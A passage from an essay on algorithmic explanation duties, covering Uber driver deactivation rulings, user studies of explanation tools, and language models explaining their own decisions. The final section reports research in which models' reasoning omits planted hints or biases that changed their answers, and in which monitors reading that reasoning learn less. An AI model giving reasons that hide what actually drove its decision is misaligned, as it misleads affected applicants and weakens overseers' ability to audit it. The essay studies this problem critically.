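A driver can't check an accusation of "fraud" without details. Suppose he took a longer route because the police had closed a bridge, and Uber's software treated the trip as an attempt to inflate the fare. He can produce evidence of the closure only if Uber tells him which trip was flagged.

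The drivers did not get their answers immediately after winning in court. In October 2023 the district court found that the information Uber had given two of them still didn't comply with the appeal ruling, and that the company had run up €584,000 in penalties. That is roughly seven minutes of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and a penalty of that size gives a large firm little financial reason to explain itself. But the judges did read what Uber had supplied and reject it as insufficient, which is evidence against the premise that authorities accept explanations without testing them. However, no court reran Uber's software to see whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

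### The fine of €825 million

A separate complaint began in France. Brahim Ben Ali and 170 other drivers filed it in 2019, according to *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from the Swiss data-rights group PersonalData.IO. The French data protection authority (CNIL) says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that it received the complaint in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. The CNIL cooperated with the Dutch authority, which had to lead the investigation because of where Uber has its headquarters.

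The complaint first led to two other fines. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million over transparency. In its decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), the authority objected that Uber had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English. Uber had also been unclear about how long it kept drivers' data and which countries outside Europe it sent the data to, as The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands* reports. The second fine, €290 million in 2024, was for transferring data to the United States.

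The third fine, of €824,990,000, came in a decision dated August 17, 2026. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a vendor's commentary, notes that the authority did not publish the full text when it announced the fine four days later. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* draws on the decision itself. The authority made two findings about different duties.

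**Automated suspension.** Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. The authority found no human involvement in these decisions, and the CNIL says there was none at all. The 2023 appeal, by contrast, concerned decisions in which employees had taken part but had not done enough.

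Uber disputes part of this finding. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also says the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only deactivations for low ratings in one year, so it doesn't show how many people Uber's software suspended between 2018 and 2022.

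The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, according to the announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*. The announcement doesn't specify which GDPR provisions Uber breached by this, and it doesn't include any of the notices drivers received. Kaamel cites a report by the news service MLex that the authority considered the reasons for deactivation insufficient, which made it hard for drivers to understand and challenge the decisions. If that is right, Uber's explanations gave too little detail, but they weren't necessarily false. The published findings do not accuse Uber of inventing reasons.

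The fine is therefore little guide to what a bad explanation costs a firm. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the decision, as summarized, doesn't divide the amount between the two findings. The total is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. In her public statement, deputy chair Monique Verdier focused on the missing human review, saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A firm could reasonably conclude that the danger lies in removing people from the decision, and pay for reviewers before paying for better explanations.

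The case also provides little evidence about opaque models. A rule that deactivates any driver whose average rating falls below a fixed number is very easy to interpret. Uber could have told a driver his rating, the cutoff and the date he fell below it without using a post-hoc method. The fraud-detection software may have been more complicated, but the announcement doesn't describe how it worked.

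Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed and, according to the authority, has since changed its practices. The fine may be overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or firms were challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. Uber is also still contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines.

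### Rules for the next deactivation

Uber points out that drivers can dispute a suspension and have a person review it. But the suspension is still an automated decision, and the driver has already lost income by the time anyone reads the appeal. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the authority thinks a human review must be able to change the outcome.

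In March 2025 the authority consulted on draft guidance about what counts as meaningful human intervention, and took the position that reviewers need real power to overrule the software. In April 2026 it published 31 pages of draft guidance on the right to an explanation, covering the boundary between general and specific explanations and the limits that trade secrets can set. In a survey it released days earlier, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

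EU countries must also bring the Platform Work Directive into national law by December 2, 2026. As Kaamel summarizes, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give its reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, should in principle send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. This protects Uber drivers more than the GDPR does, because a firm can't avoid the duty by arguing that a person made the final decision.

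### Test accounts and compulsory disclosure

Researchers who buy ads or run automated accounts don't need a court's permission, and they can repeat a test until they have enough cases. Ads aimed at a few volunteers cost little. Most of the money goes to recruiting people, writing the software and keeping it working as the platform changes. A university group can do this within an ordinary research project and may have results while the feature is still in use.

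The method works only where outsiders can subject themselves to the decision at low risk. Anyone can open a TikTok account, but a researcher can't easily pose as a hundred Uber drivers whom the software flags for fraud, or apply for loans under invented names. The platform also has to tolerate the research. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political ads and information about how they were targeted. Facebook said the extension broke its privacy rules, though the people who installed it had volunteered.

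Compulsory disclosure covers decisions that affected real people, and it can show what happened inside the firm. The courts and the Dutch authority could ask who had reviewed a driver's deactivation and what that person had been able to change. Test accounts could not have revealed this, because a driver receives the same message whether an employee spent an hour on his file or never opened it.

It is slow, however. Nearly three years passed between the drivers' lawsuit and the appeal rulings, and about six between the CNIL's receipt of the French complaint and the fine. A driver whom Uber deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for a finding that the practice was unlawful. Complaining to a data protection authority is free, but those drivers relied on a human rights association and a data-rights group to prepare and pursue the case. The fine goes to the state, so PersonalData.IO is preparing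 a class action to seek compensation, according to Reuters.

Disclosure can also give outsiders data to analyse. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation since December 2020. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, describes how drivers used access requests to obtain records of their trips. The consultancy Oxera then compared their earnings. In the Dutch data, 48 percent of drivers had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 percent had, with an average loss of £5,337 a year.

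The claimant commissioned these preliminary estimates, and no court has ruled on them. Drivers who suspect a loss may be more likely to request their data, and earnings can fall for other reasons, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. But the drivers could start investigating how Uber's pay system affected them without relying on the company's explanation of it. The foundation alleges that drivers still don't know which data Uber uses or how it affects their pay, more than three years after the appeal court ordered the company to explain this to the drivers who had sued.

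Researchers have combined the two routes on TikTok. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2024), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues asked users to request their own records under the GDPR and donate them, and collected 9.2 million video recommendations from 347 people. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues compared real users' records with those of automated accounts to help estimate which recommendations responded to a user's behaviour.

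Neither the donated records nor the automated accounts contain the calculation TikTok used to rank the videos. To establish that a particular like caused a particular recommendation, someone would have to rerun the ranking system without that like. TikTok can do this, and a regulator could use its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask for the result.

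## Experiments on whether explanations help people find a model's errors

Test accounts and compulsory disclosure can help establish whether a firm's reasons are true, but only experiments with people can show whether someone who reads a true reason would notice that the decision was wrong.

Whether an explanation helps someone find a model's errors may depend on who is looking. A developer debugging a model can run it thousands of times. An employee reviewing its decisions usually sees one file and a recommendation. The person affected has only a letter, but she knows her own circumstances better than anyone at the firm.

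### Developers looking for a fault

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model has learned to use a hospital's tag in the images as a shortcut, and the researchers wanted to find out whether explanations would help her discover this.

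The researchers deliberately trained some models to rely on misleading signals. For one model, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty group, then trained it to sort X-rays by age group. To check that it had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and measured how often the model changed its answer to pre-puberty. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal they tested. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

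When an image contained the tag, feature attribution usually highlighted it, so an engineer who already suspected that the model relied on the tag could confirm her suspicion. But the attributions also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, which might lead her to reject a sound model. None of the attribution methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

An engineer who suspects nothing might look only at images that don't contain the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions that flawed and sound models produced for such images and concluded that they would not alert her. Their figures leave some doubt, because for three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the flawed and sound models' attributions on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39. That is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the attributions did differ.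 But the engineer has no sound model to compare hers with, so she can't see the difference.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants assessed models that identify dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw feature attributions, the training images that had most influenced the model, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to something a person has named in advance, such as floppy ears. These were the median ratings:

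| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the flawed model. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided engineer may well approve the model. But participants who saw only predictions rated both models the same, while those who saw attributions or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower. These explanations therefore made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed model.

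Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. The warning mattered because a concept score can reveal a shortcut only if somebody thinks to test for it. A bank's developer who suspects that her model relies on postcodes can use an explanation tool to check, but she can't rely on the tool to alert her to a problem she doesn't already suspect. She has one advantage over the engineer with the X-rays, because the inputs to a credit model have names, and "postcode" near the top of a list is easier to notice than a slight blur in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say that their findings may not apply to other data.

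More recent methods may reveal more. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different explanation methods expose unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to specific regions of training images and report that this exposes shortcuts that conventional attribution misses. Both results concern what an explanation contains, and a developer still has to notice the shortcut in it.

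Professional data scientists often miss a model's errors even when they have explanations of it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on census data, in which the researchers had planted common problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Six participants used an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP, a popular package that calculates Shapley values, to explain an opaque model.

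Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. The test was lenient, because the researchers asked about the affected inputs directly and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 participants questioned the ages. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under different names. Yet on average they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant, who was using the interpretable model, wrote of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

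Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and about as willing to put the model into use. Of all respondents, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. Users of the interpretable model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled.

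Everyone in both studies had an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether people would have found more problems without one. The 11 data scientists were also mostly unfamiliar with the data, whereas a bank's developers usually know theirs. But later work supports the finding that people trust these tools too much. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* adds that when two explanation methods disagree, data scientists often favour the one that better fits their intuition. A developer who does this is unlikely to discover that her intuition is wrong.

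In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), researchers found an error in their data by testing their explanations instead of just reading them. The models they studied predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Duplicate rows had leaked the correct prediction into an input that was supposed to record only the student's recent answers, so this input ranked first of 13 in importance. The researchers discovered the leak by removing inputs and measuring the effect. After they rebuilt the data, the input's average attribution fell from 1.384 to 0.213, and it dropped to fifth place. They withdrew a finding that had depended on the faulty data, along with any advice about spacing out revision that relied on it.

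This is a single case without a comparison group, but it is evidence against the premise that post-hoc explanations don't expose errors. The researchers point out that a model's overall accuracy doesn't reliably reveal such faults. A lender that validated its reasons for denials might find faults in its own data the same way.

An applicant benefits only if the firm then fixes the fault. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes the Federal Reserve's non-binding guidance on banks' models, which recommends that independent teams challenge a model and have enough influence to change it. Fixing the fault can also take more than deleting an input, as FinRegLab found when it dropped the inputs that contributed most to a disparity.

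### Employees reviewing a decision

Employees who review a model's recommendations need to follow the good ones and overrule the bad ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people do this. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. The researchers varied whether participants could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In most of the experiments, they also varied whether the model used two inputs or eight. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the comparisons.

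The hardest test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because the formula did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the formula corrected the price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and New York prices reduced to typical American ones, gave the same result.

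In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them its formula made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the formula again made participants worse at correcting mistakes, but the effect essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the formula gave participants so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

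These experiments used an interpretable model, so a bank that replaces its opaque model with a points table can't assume that its loan officers will catch more mistakes. The table could still help a developer find a bad rule before the model handles any applications, even if a loan officer with the same table would miss the rule's effect on a particular file. Participants who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting what the model would do, and the researchers had used the formula to choose apartments it would misprice.

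Research on post-hoc explanations has also found little benefit for reviewers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that some studies found explanations improved decisions, while others found negligible effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which help from AI improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. It also cites several studies in which explanations made people follow advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

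*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns that overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 90 of 100 loan files, and an employee follows it 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She gets 74 files right, 72 by following good recommendations and two by overruling bad ones. If explanations persuade her to follow the model 90 percent of the time, she gets 82 right. The bank could then truthfully report that explanations had made its reviews more accurate, even though she now catches only one of the model's ten errors instead of two.

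Employees may also like explanations that don't change what they do. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that gives advice on nurses' schedules. Participants looked at the explanations and valued them, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. The researchers suspect that the explanations weren't prominent or concise enough to have more effect.

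*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

There are exceptions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on evaluating tutors' feedback, cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognize when an AI system was wrong. It also notes that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which explanations helped people judge their own abilities and decide what to delegate, provided the explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own. In the last two cases, the explanation gave people a discrepancy to investigate, which an explanation that only makes a recommendation sound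 sensible does not do.

Firms can also change the procedure instead of the explanation. One approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people work harder to accept advice, which reduces over-reliance according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking employees for their own judgment before they see the model's, as in their third experiment. For a firm that reviews thousands of decisions a day, either step would take staff time that an automatic explanation doesn't.

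This matters for the human review that European law sometimes requires. The Dutch authority in the Uber case wanted reviewers who could change the outcome, but a reviewer with full power to overrule the software may rarely do so if every suspension comes with a plausible explanation. The premise that explanations don't help people correct errors has more experimental support for reviewers than for the other two groups.

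But most of this evidence comes from volunteers, who differ from staff in ways that could bias the results in either direction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tests several kinds of explanation on a task close to a loan officer's. Its participants, 288 people online according to CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), practised on eight loan requests and then decided eight more. A loan officer who has handled thousands of files may notice an odd one sooner, but she may also have a quota to meet or a manager who asks her to justify every override. Experience may not help if it makes people overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people by He and colleagues, in which participants who overestimated their competence tended to reject good advice.

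### People affected by the decision

An explanation may reassure customers even if it has no content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from an experiment at a library copying machine. When a researcher asked to go first to make a few copies, without giving a reason, 60 percent of people agreed. When the researcher added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93 percent agreed, almost the same as with a real reason.

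Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock app that planned meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, such as one saying the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations, which covered calories, nutritional values and the app's level of certainty.

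| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the app's algorithm and recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad it recommended for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With groups this small, the difference between eight and six could easily be due to chance. The salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since it suited the mother's diet even though she disliked it. All the participants had a background in IT, and nothing was at stake for them. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often people overlook errors. But it gives a reason to doubt customer surveys, because refused applicants could say they understood a firm's letter even if it contained no information.

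Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. Trust is the wrong measure of whether a firm has met an explanation duty, though the firm may welcome it. If an applicant's file contains someone else's missed payments, a good explanation would give her reason to distrust the decision.

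Even a faithful explanation may not give people enough information to understand a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports tests of whether attribution maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, helped people learn how a model classified pictures. When the important regions looked similar across categories, the maps didn't help, however faithful they were. The proposed reason is that a map shows people where to look but not what the model detects there. A credit denial notice that lists only "length of residence" has the same limitation.

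None of these participants received a decision about their own lives, so the results are hard to apply to a refused applicant. She knows when she moved house and whether she paid her bills, so she can recognize a false entry that a volunteer would have no reason to question. She would find it much harder to detect a fault in the model, because she has one letter and no other files to compare with hers. Most of the experiments above tested whether people could find faults in a model or its training data, or reject its bad advice, so they don't show that a denial notice is useless for finding a mistake in one's own records.

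*Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper titled "Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans". If the title is accurate, researchers rarely test explanations on people.

A direct test of denial notices would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask volunteers to apply for mock loans with their real details, secretly alter one entry in each file, and refuse the applications because of that entry. Some volunteers would receive a letter naming the altered entry, and others a letter with no reasons. The researchers would count how many in each group disputed the altered entry. They should also send a third group an empty explanation, which Eiband and colleagues recommend as a way to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

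## Language models that write the reasons for their own decisions

In most of the experiments above, a separate tool or a visible formula supplied the explanation. A bank can now instead give an application to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask for a decision and the reasons in one reply. The reasons read like a careful loan officer's letter and add only a few lines to the output.

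### Where the written reason comes from

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next given everything before it. It produces an explanation of a refusal in the same way. Sarkar (2024) therefore argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanation is just another output and deserves no more trust than the decision.

An attribution tool reruns the model on altered files, so its result comes from the model's behaviour. A language model that writes "your debts are too high for your income" is making a claim without such a test, though somebody could test it by rerunning the model on an altered file.

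Sarkar also argues that such an explanation cannot reflect how the model reached its output, because the model has no access to that information. This claim is probably too strong. When a model generates an explanation in the same conversation as the decision, it draws on intermediate results from processing the application, so the explanation could reflect them, though nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

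There is more reason to trust text that the model writes before it answers, because that text feeds into the answer. Developers train many newer models to work through a problem in writing first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. If a model calculates that repayments would take 48 percent of an applicant's income and then refuses her, the refusal may well depend on that figure. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Even reasoning that the answer depends on can leave out something else that mattered.

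### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can check for such omissions by planting an influence themselves. In 2023, as Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. These included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and a clue in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so a more detailed account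 isn't necessarily more accurate.

In a loan file, the equivalent of a hint might be a branch manager's note saying he expects a refusal. If the note changes the model's decision but the model's explanation mentions only debt, the applicant never learns about the note.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Among answers influenced by the hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

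A keyword search in the same study found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers may simply be shorter. The gap matters for explanation duties either way, because a firm would normally send the customer something like the final answer and keep the reasoning to itself.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers inserted hints into the reasoning itself and checked whether the model's later explanation disclosed them. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible hints 35.3 percent of the time and extreme ones 5.1 percent.

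When a model doesn't mention a hint it used, the rest of its reasoning may still be true, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can also be faithful. For instance, a model might use a hint to decide which answer to check first and then check it properly. But the omission matters to a refused applicant if the decision would have been different without the hint.

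There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models predicted how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Such explanations are useful clues, but a credit denial notice has to be right about one particular applicant.

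The reasoning of newer models isn't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change had influenced Astra's answer. Under ordinary conditions, the second model learned less from Astra's reasoning than from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing.

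In two of the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was long. In one of them, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to the same kind of question, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. Reading the reasoning also revealed much more than looking only at actions and final answers.

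OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's architecture until people can't follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Loans, jobs and university places

Exam questions with planted hints are very different from loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, they searched for factors that changed the models' decisions but that the models didn't cite in their reasoning.

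1. A language model read 30 of the applications and proposed factors that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style.
2. For each factor, it wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The model under test decided both versions. The researchers counted the applications on which its decisions differed, and tested whether one version won more often than chance would explain.
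4. Another language model read the reasoning behind those differing decisions. A factor counted as unstated if no more than 30 percent of them cited it as a justification.

The effect of a factor is the difference between the two versions' approval rates:

Δ = (A − B) / N

- A is the number of applications that the model approved only in the version with the factor.
- B is the number it approved only in the version without the factor.
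- N is the number of applications tested.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In one pair, the model refused an applicant, citing his debt-to-income ratio, but approved him when his religion was changed, reasoning that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

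These were the unstated factors in the loan task:

| Version with more approvals | Models affected | Difference in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
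| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, again without citing these factors. The university results showed preferences in the same direction. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race or religion, whichever group benefits.

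Demographic factors appeared far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's responses than in those of the other models. One factor related to race appeared in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. Training a model to reason didn't seem to reduce the number of unstated factors. In the loan task, QwQ-32B had as many as a similar model without that training.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants. The method found 85 percent of the preferences the model was told to hide, and it never classified an openly stated preference as hidden. The results still call for caution because the 95 percent confidence interval included zero for about a third of the effects. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor, and companies have since released newer models.

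An earlier paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), found larger gaps in hiring. When the researchers added realistic details to their prompts, such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. The models' reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications. When the researchers neutralized the internal signals associated with race and sex, the gaps fell below 2.5 percent, which is strong evidence that those characteristics had influenced the decisions.

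### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

Language models can also write the reasons for decisions that other systems make. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including simplified versions of the US rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. In one example, a family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies them. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

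Because the rules were known exactly, Arunkumar could calculate whether any change to the facts cited in an explanation would reverse the refusal. When a refusal had several causes, the explanations of the leading commercial models passed this test 92 to 99 percent of the time, compared with only 23 to 70 percent for the smallest models. Most of the weaker models did considerably better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

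Checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't reveal the problem. Three language models rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations as correct, but their ratings barely indicated whether acting on an explanation would change the decision. Two of the three did much better when asked that question directly.

Gemma-4-31B passed the test 97 percent of the time when it had the text of the rules, but 58 percent when it saw only the application and the decision. On public housing, its pass rate fell from 100 to 15 percent. A language model that explains an opaque credit score is in much the same position as Gemma without the rules, unless the bank also tells it which factors drove the score.

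### Whether a written reason is enough

A language model can easily write a letter that meets an explanation duty in form, because it can give specific reasons in plain language. But Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered, and the GDPR requires an account of what the firm "actually applied". A well-written sentence about debt meets neither standard if the decision depended on the applicant's informal English.

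The effects that Arcuschin and colleagues measured were small, so most of a bank's letters may still name the right reasons. But without further tests, neither the bank nor the applicant can tell which letters are wrong.

Good writing can make an unfounded reason harder to notice. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but unfounded reason for a credit decision may be more persuasive than the correct one. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred a specially trained language model's explanations of mortgage decisions to those of a model without that training, partly because they were clearer. This preference doesn't show that the stated reasons drove the decisions.

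It is unclear whether any regulator or court has ruled on a language model's account of its own decision under an explanation duty. One US ruling from May 2026 involves similar facts but different law. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) considered the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants. According to SDNY Blog, staff at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had given ChatGPT brief descriptions of grants and asked it to say whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion and to explain its answer briefly.

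The judge found the terminations unlawful, partly on free-speech and equal-protection grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports. According to the Miami Herald, she held the government responsible for ChatGPT's output and found "not a scintilla of evidence" that staff had meaningfully reviewed whether its rationales made sense. Such a judge would probably have little sympathy for a bank that sent out a model's reasons without reading them. Even a reviewer who finds a rationale sensible, though, still doesn't know whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision.

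### What validation would require

To check the reasons in a refusal letter, a bank would have to change the factor the letter names and run the application again. It would need many runs, because a language model may answer differently each time. Suppose the letter gives debt as the reason. If the model rejects the original application in 90 of 100 runs and still rejects it in 88 of 100 after the bank halves the debt figure, the amount of debt probably wasn't the main reason.

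*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the models are sensitive to small changes in input. A bank could allow for this by also making changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a sentence, and checking that changing the factor named in the explanation has a clearly larger effect.

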